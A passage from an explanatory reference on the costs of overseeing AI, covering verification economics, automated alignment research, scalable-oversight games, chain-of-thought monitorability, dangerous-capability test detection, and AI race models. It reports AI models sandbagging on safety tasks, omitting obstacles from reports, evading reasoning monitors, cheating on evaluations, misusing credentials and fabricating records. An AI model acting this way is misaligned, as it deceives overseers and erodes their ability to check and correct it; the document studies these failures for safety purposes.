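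### Whether people are the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader claim. As AI agents take over more work, they argue, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify what the agents have done. Their model compares two costs for each task:

*c*ₐ = *H* / (*K* · *N*) and *c*ᵥ = *w* · *t* / *S*

The cost of automating a task, *c*ₐ, rises with its complexity *H* and falls as computing power *K* and the stock of knowledge *N* grow. The cost of verifying the result, *c*ᵥ, depends on the verifier's wage *w* and experience *S*, and on *t*, the time it takes to find out whether the result is good. This takes milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment.

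Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but leaves the cost of verification unchanged. Hiring more experienced experts may not help, because although they work faster, each check costs more if wages rise faster than experience. For example, if the wage grows with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much and needs a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much.

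As in the earlier budget example, a firm in this model skips any check that costs more than it is worth to the firm. The amount of checking therefore depends on both human capacity and who pays for failures.

Some evidence supports the claim that people are a bottleneck. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports an estimate that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many in 2025. Their number grew roughly 29 percent a year, while Anthropic's spending on computation grows about fourfold a year. The comparison is loose because researchers can become more productive, but they would need to become far more productive for verification to keep up.

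The model itself is weaker evidence. Catalini and colleagues leave computing power out of the formula for verification, so the widening gap between the two costs follows from an assumption. They also reclassify a check as ordinary automated work once a machine can do it, which makes the remaining verification human by definition. Yet checking can take much less effort than doing. A computer can confirm a formal mathematical proof that was very hard to find, and a programmer can often test code without understanding every line. The claim that the gap will widen is most convincing for judgements whose results are slow to appear or ambiguous, such as whether a model that behaves well today will still behave well with more power and less supervision.

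How much this limits oversight depends on whether machines can take over those judgements too. Catalini and colleagues add a second formula for this case, in which machine checking gets cheaper as computing power grows. They warn that machine checking can create false confidence, because a checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

### Automated alignment researchers

The main reply to the claim that oversight must fall behind is that AI can do the overseeing, so oversight will get cheaper along with everything else AI does. The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen and colleagues chose ten well-known alignment failures, including deception, excessive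 agreement with users and invented facts, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model and wrote up each method before seeing its results. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. When the monitor approved a method, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

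A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well on 60 percent of test cases before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

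On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better than the untrained model in almost all the simulated conversations.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding chips, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

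The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try a method, look at the score and improve it, while the researchers had one attempt and saw no results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raises it somewhat. The price difference is real, but it applies to searching for fixes once someone has built a good test. People chose the ten failures, and the agents needed benchmarks that someone had already validated.

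In a test closer to what a developer needs, Chen and colleagues also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

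How much AI agents lower the oversight bill depends on how much human work remains. In the earlier budget example, oversight cost 15 for every capability step of 10. Suppose 10 of that 15 pays for work that agents can do at $4 an hour instead of $150, and the other 5 pays for human judgement. The bill then falls to about 5.3, and the ratio of oversight cost to capability cost falls from 1.5 to about 0.5. But if the agents produce so much that people need twice as long to review it, the bill is about 10.3 and the ratio rises back above 1. Agents can also do capability research, which would lower the cost of the capability step and raise the ratio further.

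Chen and colleagues also worry about that last possibility. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took minutes. Some alignment failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and finding them may take many long runs. Capability research usually gets faster feedback, so alignment could improve more slowly even if agents work equally hard on both.

### A weaker overseer and a stronger system

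When a new model is more capable than any trusted one, a weaker system has to oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the overseer's chances change as the difference grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each side with the Elo system, which comes from chess:

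*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400))

*P* is the overseer's chance of winning, *E*ₒ is its rating at the game and *E*ₛ is the rating of the system it oversees. An overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 percent of the time when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then estimated how skill in each role depends on a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

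| Game | Overseer's task | Success when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

The much higher result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. At this capability gap, oversight either failed in most games or did little better than chance.

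These figures already assume that the overseer gets help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of four stages has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 66 percent of the time.

How much the overseer and the model it oversees each improve with general ability matters as well as the current gap between them. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become harder to judge, so more capable models would make this kind of oversight easier. In the code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, but the stronger attackers mainly wrote more code that worked, and their hidden flaws were no harder to spot. A developer can therefore improve its chances of successful oversight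 by choosing forms in which the overseer gains more from each advance than the model it oversees.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models opposed oversight only because they were instructed to, so the percentages are not estimates of the chance of controlling a real system. The finding that success depends on the capability gap between overseer and system is more useful. Claude Sonnet 5 was only 2 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so we can infer little from its success about larger gaps. A company can keep the gap small by improving its models in small steps and checking each one before using it to oversee the next. A race gives companies a reason to take larger steps and skip some checks.

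### Checking the checker

Even a capable overseer with no hidden aims can make mistakes that people fail to notice. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that such mistakes could lead a developer to release a dangerous model while believing it was safe. They distinguish tasks with clear success criteria, such as proving a theorem, from those that depend on judgement. Alignment research involves many judgements that people make badly, such as how well good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in the world.

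Combining evidence is one of these judgements. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they all fail for the same reason, all three miss it once in 10 cases. A safety assessment that wrongly assumes independence would then understate the chance of missing the model a hundredfold, even though each test result is reported correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common when copies of one model, with the same training, do most of the research.

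They also expect the remaining mistakes to be harder for people to catch. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. In most sciences, later experiments gradually expose mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment may come to light only after the model has done harm.

None of this contradicts Chen and colleagues, who chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and two-thirds of these cases were only reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for a model that is.

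OpenAI has since found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks when researchers described them as safety research. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the company's report that the model completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria on these tasks, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as capability research. At those rates, the same agent time produces about 1.6 times as much capability work as safety work. In most of the work sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

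The motive is unknown. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the model may find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. If so, the problem might be fairly easy to fix. OpenAI's previous model did not have it. The motive matters less for the cost of oversight than the result does, because a company that relied on this model for both kinds of research would unintentionally speed up capability more than safety. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra adds that the later model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a bad trait in a safety researcher.

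### The price of readable reasoning

One of the cheapest forms of oversight is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it works on a problem. Another AI system can scan this text for signs of deception or forbidden plans, and investigators can use it after an accident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, said the inquiry would have been much harder without these records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

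This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In March 2026 the evidence was encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking could change its reasoning on request in only 0.3 percent of tests with long records. OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra were much less reassuring. In tests with shorter records, the model followed such requests 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The March and September figures are not directly comparable because longer records are harder for models to control, but the increase across the three newer models is large.

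The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview says the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The company also reports that Astra behaves better overall, producing roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good news if the monitors still catch what they used to, but this is harder to confirm when the reasoning is less informative. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading this kind of monitoring, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

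Models' reasoning has become less transparent partly to save computation, according to an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, as described by Inc. Russia. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. That extra computation is a safety tax, which a company serving millions of requests pays on each of them.

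OpenAI also used a new design called a looped Transformer in Astra. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about its effect on Astra than about rivals adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. If every developer followed such a standard, none could cut its costs below its rivals' by giving up readable reasoning.

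## How spending on tests turns into early warning

Paying for tests gives a developer a chance to learn that a system is dangerous before it does harm. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how much warning a set of tests gives and simulates how that warning changes when competition reduces funding for new tests.

### The highest danger detected

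The model places danger on a single scale, and each test covers one level of it. A low-level test might be a set of written biology questions for an AI model. A high-level test might be a threat simulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of novices who act out the core steps of a biological attack, some with the AI model's help and some without. Testers then measure how much the AI model raised the novices' success rate.

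A test never detects danger above a system's true level, *y*ₜ, but it may miss danger below that level because tests are imperfect. The estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test has detected danger, so it is a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. Bova and colleagues chose this estimate because most organisations that test for dangerous abilities want to spot them as early as possible.

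Test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level *y*. The chance that the estimate is no higher than *ŷ* is

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ

The estimate stays that low only if every test between *ŷ* and the true level misses. The tests in a thin slice of the scale, of width d*u*, miss with probability 1 − *r*(*u*) d*u*, and multiplying these probabilities over all the slices gives the exponential. If sensitivity is 0.5 across two levels, the integral is 1 and there is a 37 percent chance that every test in that range misses.

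Three measures of the tests' quality follow from this formula. Bias is the average estimate minus the true level. It is never above zero here, because the model has no false alarms, so its size can be called the shortfall. The chance of a missed crossing is *F*(*y*\*), the probability that the estimate is still below a danger threshold *y*\* after the system has passed it. The detection lag is the average delay between a crossing and its detection, counting only the crossings that the tests detect.

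### A threshold at level 5

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results if the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step.

When the system reaches level 6, the strong tests have an 86 percent chance of having detected the crossing, and the weak tests 39 percent. By level 10, the probability that the weak tests have still missed it is 0.08, from exp(−0.5 × 5), which matches the paper's "just under 0.1". The average lag is 0.5 steps for the strong tests and 1.55 for the weak ones, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 in the paper.

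If the evaluators run out of money to test for severe dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the strong tests miss the crossing with probability exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 0.09. The weak tests miss it with probability exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 0.41. The paper rounds these to 0.1 and 0.4.

| Sensitivity | Average shortfall at level 5 | Average shortfall at level 10 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
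|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 1.4 |

The average lag can be misleading because it excludes crossings that the tests never detect. When the evaluators cut testing above level 6, the weak tests' lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27, although the tests have become much worse. They now miss many crossings that they would have detected late. If we count each miss as a delay of five steps, the average delay rises from 1.8 to 2.8. A developer that reported only the average lag for the dangers it detected could therefore appear to improve by testing less.

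Tests that concentrate on severe danger (last row of the table) almost never miss the crossing, but their estimates average only about 1 when the system reaches the threshold. A government relying on them would believe the danger was far away until shortly after the system had crossed the threshold.

The chance of missing the crossing also depends on where the threshold is. If it were at level 8, in the range where sensitivity is only 0.1, either of the two sets of tests with reduced funding would miss the crossing 82 percent of the time.

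### When money for new tests dries up

Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce this kind of gap. AI products benefit from network effects, where a system with many users attracts more, so releasing first is valuable. A company that can guess when its rival will release also has an informal deadline, which pushes it to keep testing short and predictable. As tentative evidence, they cite how little time outside evaluators get. METR tested OpenAI's o1 model before release with far fewer resources than would count as conservative under METR's own example protocol.

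Their simulation begins with generous funding for tests somewhat ahead of the current systems, so the estimates are accurate for a while, and the shortfall even shrinks. Investment in new tests then falls as competitive pressure grows. Nothing seems wrong at first, because the systems are still within the range the early tests cover. Once the systems outgrow those tests, the shortfall rises sharply just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing collapses.

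The third row of the table gives a rough idea of how this would look from outside. As the system climbs from level 6 to level 10, the average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4. To anyone who reads only the test results, danger seems to have levelled off. Bova and colleagues describe a similar case, in which funding for new tests has fallen and measured danger is rising more slowly. They note that it is hard to tell a real slowdown from a lack of testing. People are more likely to mistake one for the other when the tests have been right for years, because they have reason to trust them.

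But Bova and colleagues' simulation assumes this fall in investment. The assumption comes from earlier models of races, which predict that developers cut safety work when being first is valuable. Bova and colleagues do not derive it as an equilibrium of their own model or estimate it from spending data. The simulation shows how a fall in investment would affect early warning, but provides no evidence that investment is falling.

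Some recent evidence points the other way. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that companies were investing in evaluation systems they could use throughout development instead of only before launch. The article gives no spending figures, so the increase may be small. Sensitivity could also fall even as spending rises. Bova and colleagues assume that the same resources buy about the same sensitivity at every level of danger, but as models improve, tests need longer tasks, and timing experts on those tasks is more expensive. If a test at the next level costs six times as much as a test at the previous one, a company that triples its budget can buy only half as many tests.

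Bova and colleagues doubt that testing after release makes up for gaps in earlier testing, even though more people then have access to the system and the release deadline has passed. Companies still compete to look safe, which favours tests of problems that shrink as models improve, and outside researchers soon have to prepare for the next model.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator's budget buys ten units of sensitivity to divide among the ten levels. Putting them all below the threshold at level 5 gives a sensitivity of 2 in that range, and the estimate is only half a level too low as the system approaches the threshold, but the tests can never detect the crossing. Putting them all above the threshold detects the crossing after half a step on average, but gives no warning beforehand. An even split underestimates the system by about one level at the threshold, detects the crossing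 about one step late on average, and has a 0.7 percent chance of missing it.

Evaluators could put all their money into tests at and just below the next system's level of danger if they knew that level exactly, but they have to predict it from past estimates that are probably too low. Suppose the current system is at level 5, the team estimates 4.5, and it builds tests up to one level above its estimate. The next system is at level 6, but the tests stop at 5.5, so the new estimate is likely to be around 5. The team then builds tests up to level 6, but the following system is at level 7, so the estimate is likely to be around 5.5. In two steps, the shortfall has grown from half a level to about one and a half, even though the team tested diligently each time.

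Tests aimed only at a distant threshold have other problems. The threshold may be too high, so that harm occurs before any test detects danger. Governments and companies may also need years to prepare a response. And if the tests find nothing for a long time, funders may decide the danger is remote and cut the budget. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier, which track the trend, and tests for severe danger, which limit how late that danger can be detected.

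Within each part of the budget, some methods are better value than others. Researchers at the European Commission and its AI Office (2026) compared types of evaluation by how effective and how burdensome they are, using tests of whether AI can find software vulnerabilities as an example. The AI security company Irregular explains in its summary of the work, *Science Policy Forum Paper*, that some methods are not worth requiring because another is at least as effective and takes less effort.

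Evaluators who are short of money may drop the tests of severe danger first, because those tests are the most expensive. Bova (2025) simulated this in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, using METR's data on the cost of running tasks. A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. If an evaluation has the same number of tasks in each doubling of length from 1 hour to 64, half of its cost goes to tasks longer than about 32 hours. Dropping these halves the cost and removes only a sixth of the tasks, but they are the ones that would reveal the most capable systems.

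How much this matters depends on how evaluators turn results into an estimate. Bova simulated models up to 2030, with a threshold at tasks that take a person about 12 days. One method added up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. When the hardest tasks were missing, models could not score points for them, so the method detected the threshold late or never. METR's method fits a curve to the decline in success as tasks get longer and estimates the model's ability from that curve. It showed no such delay, even with a much smaller budget.

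This suggests that better analysis can partly make up for a smaller testing budget. But the simulation was close to ideal for METR's method, because the simulated models' success rates followed the same type of curve that the method fits. Real models are less regular, and fitting a curve helps little when a model passes nearly every task in the set.

Waiting to build tests also makes them more expensive. An evaluator that adds 0.5 units of testing at each of five steps ends with 2.5 units, which leaves an 8 percent chance of a miss, as in the earlier example. One that starts three steps late has to add 1.25 units at each remaining step to reach the same total. Those units cost more because the late starter has to find and train more people at once. It also has less information about how quickly danger is rising, so it may have to test a wider range of levels to be sure of covering the right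 one.

### If capability moves twice as fast

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which raises the question of how a doubled pace would affect early warning. Cyber abilities may have sped up too. AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks was about half its estimate from three months earlier.

The following calculation is this reference's own and does not come from Bova and colleagues. If danger rises by two levels per step instead of one, and evaluators still build the same amount of testing per step, each new level gets half the testing. A sensitivity of 2 becomes 1, and 0.5 becomes 0.25.

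| Sensitivity at the original speed | Chance of a miss at the original speed | Chance of a miss at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 29% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 64% |

Halving the sensitivity halves the exponent in the formula, so each chance of a miss becomes the square root of what it was. The strong tests still lag by about half a step on average, but in that time the system now climbs a whole level past the threshold instead of half a level.

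This result depends on evaluators being unable to build tests any faster. If the tests for every level already existed, faster progress would not make evaluators miss more crossings, though it would leave less time to respond. AI could help build tests, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes a task that asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

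A developer can compensate for slow test-building by acting on a lower estimate, which is the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress is too fast for its buffer. In the model, the alarm must be set 2.3/*r* below the level 5 threshold to have a 90 percent chance of going off before the system reaches it. With strong tests that is 1.15 levels, so the developer acts when its estimate reaches 3.85. With weak tests it has to act at 0.4, which is almost no danger. If progress is twice as fast, the alarm must be set at 2.7 with strong tests, and no setting on the scale gives a 90 percent chance with weak tests.

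Good tests therefore let a cautious developer advance its AI's capabilities much further before it has to stop. This gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for tests, which works against the fall in investment that Bova and colleagues assume.

### Where the assumptions fail

AISI tracks chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy separately, because a model can be far ahead in one and ordinary in another. In its update, METR found uneven progress even within AI research, with models weaker at work that takes judgement than at coding. Testing for several kinds of danger means dividing the same budget among them. If an evaluator divides a sensitivity of 2 equally among four kinds, each gets 0.5, and the chance of missing a crossing in any one of them rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 8 percent. A single scale also hides combinations of abilities, and Bova and colleagues expect the greatest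 risks to come from systems that have several dangerous abilities at once, such as long-term planning and deception.

The simulations also assume that once a test has detected a danger, every later system will show it too. This saves money, because evaluators only need to run tests above their last estimate. But in AISI's experiments, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. The assumption is safer for the frontier as a whole, since an older model keeps an ability even if a newer one lacks it. To make a decision about one new model, evaluators have to repeat the old tests.

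The omission of false alarms is more serious. An agent that lacks the ability a test is meant to measure can still pass by cheating, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in its evaluations of frontier models. Even without cheating, a pass may overstate what a model can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than benchmark trends imply.

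Because the estimate is the highest danger detected, a single false alarm can set it. If an evaluator runs 20 severe tests and each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 33 percent chance of at least one. Competition makes this worse, because a company close to a release date has a reason to treat a real warning as a false one. Bova and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The company may therefore release the system even if the tests detect the danger with almost no lag.

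The model also excludes AI systems that underperform on purpose, although Bova and colleagues discuss the problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that an AI system is unable to pursue hidden aims. The review lists deliberate underperformance, poor tools and awareness of being tested among the reasons a system may have an ability even if it fails a test for it.

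Deliberate underperformance does more damage than independent test errors because a system that hides its abilities may fail all the severe tests together, as with the shared errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Adding more tests of the same kind may therefore not help.

Models that know they are being tested do not always look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, but their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded in 61 percent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 23 percent when they mistook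 it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between tests and real cases is approximate.

That study shows that a model's guess about a test can change the result in either direction. It doesn't show how often models hide dangerous abilities, because it concerns how they behave, not what they can do. OpenAI also runs auditing agents that use large amounts of computation to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user.

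## Why rivals underspend on safety: models of a single decision

Bova and colleagues assumed that competition shrinks testing budgets because earlier models of technology races predict it. In the simplest of those models, the prisoner's dilemma, each developer makes one choice, whether to hurry. Each gains by hurrying whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither hurried. Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply this model to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. But developers can usually cut a test programme by a tenth or by half, rather than having to choose between full safety and none. A model that allows partial cuts can predict how large they will be.

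### How a small lead limits safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI is its capability *c*, which ranges from 0 to a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

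The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

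*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity.

For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, its score would fall to 0, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The runner-up would compete, because winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.4.

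With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the lead is 0.3 but the enmity is 1, the risk is 70 percent. The leader wins in each case. It cuts safety because of what the runner-up could do, so a company can take large risks even if it never falls behind.

Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects. In their model, less enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

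### The price of safety in lost ground

In this model, µ sets how much capability matters relative to safety. It is the largest possible capability gap between teams, and complete safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. If µ is 4, the gap can be as large as four units, and capability mostly decides who wins. If µ is 0.5, complete safety lowers a team's score by twice the largest possible gap, so a weak team can easily win by neglecting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, describes a high µ as a case where firms probably give up a smaller proportion of their score for a given level of safety.

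When teams know each other's capabilities and µ is below *e*, the average risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of teams. A longer formula covers higher values of µ. With an enmity of 1, the two formulas give these risks:

| Range of capability, µ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 92% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% |

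Extra teams add to the risk because they crowd the same range of capability. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

A small change to the model, made for this reference, adds a variable *k* for the capability a team gives up for complete safety. The score becomes *c* − *k* · *s*, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*k* · *e*). In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, raising *k* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.4. Lowering *k* from 1 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety to 1, which is complete safety.

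This *k* resembles the oversight cost ratio but measures ground lost to rivals instead of money. A test that causes a long delay therefore raises *k* even if it is cheap, while monitoring that runs alongside development may be expensive but raise *k* only slightly.

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ because it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches where a team gains little by taking risks.

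### Many firms and one pool of resources

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* start with a fixed capability, whereas real companies have to build theirs with money, chips and staff that they could have used for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

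If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and doom is more likely when it does. This result applies when total resources are fixed, but a new company normally brings new investors, which changes both the number of firms and the resources they have.

When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

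Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom is a loss of 200 for every firm. With two firms and a 10 percent risk of doom, each firm expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200, or 25. With ten firms and a 40 percent risk, each expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 200, or −74. A firm that drops out gives up an expected gain of 6 but still faces an expected loss of 80 from its rivals, so it keeps racing, although all ten firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

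Making doom worse doesn't change this decision. If doom means a loss of 400, a firm's expected payoff is −154 if it races and −160 if it drops out, so racing is still better by 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result for the timing of deployment. The risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares its options, however large the catastrophe.

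The cancellation fails if a firm can change the risk by itself. Suppose one firm's exit lowered the chance of doom from 40 to 36 percent. The firm would then get −72 by leaving and −74 by staying, so it would leave, and a worse doom would give it even more reason to do so. The argument that fear cannot stop a race is therefore most convincing when many similar developers each believe that their own restraint would achieve nothing.

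In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on capability. When there are many, extra resources raise it. A plausible reason is that a firm with good prospects has something to protect by being careful, while a firm that is losing the race does not. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

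A firm in this model can also gain by committing to move slowly. Its rivals slow down in response only if they believe the commitment and care enough about doom, but when they do, all the firms can end up better off. In the earlier budget example, the careful developer fell behind because its rival's behaviour did not depend on its own.

### When more rivals mean more care

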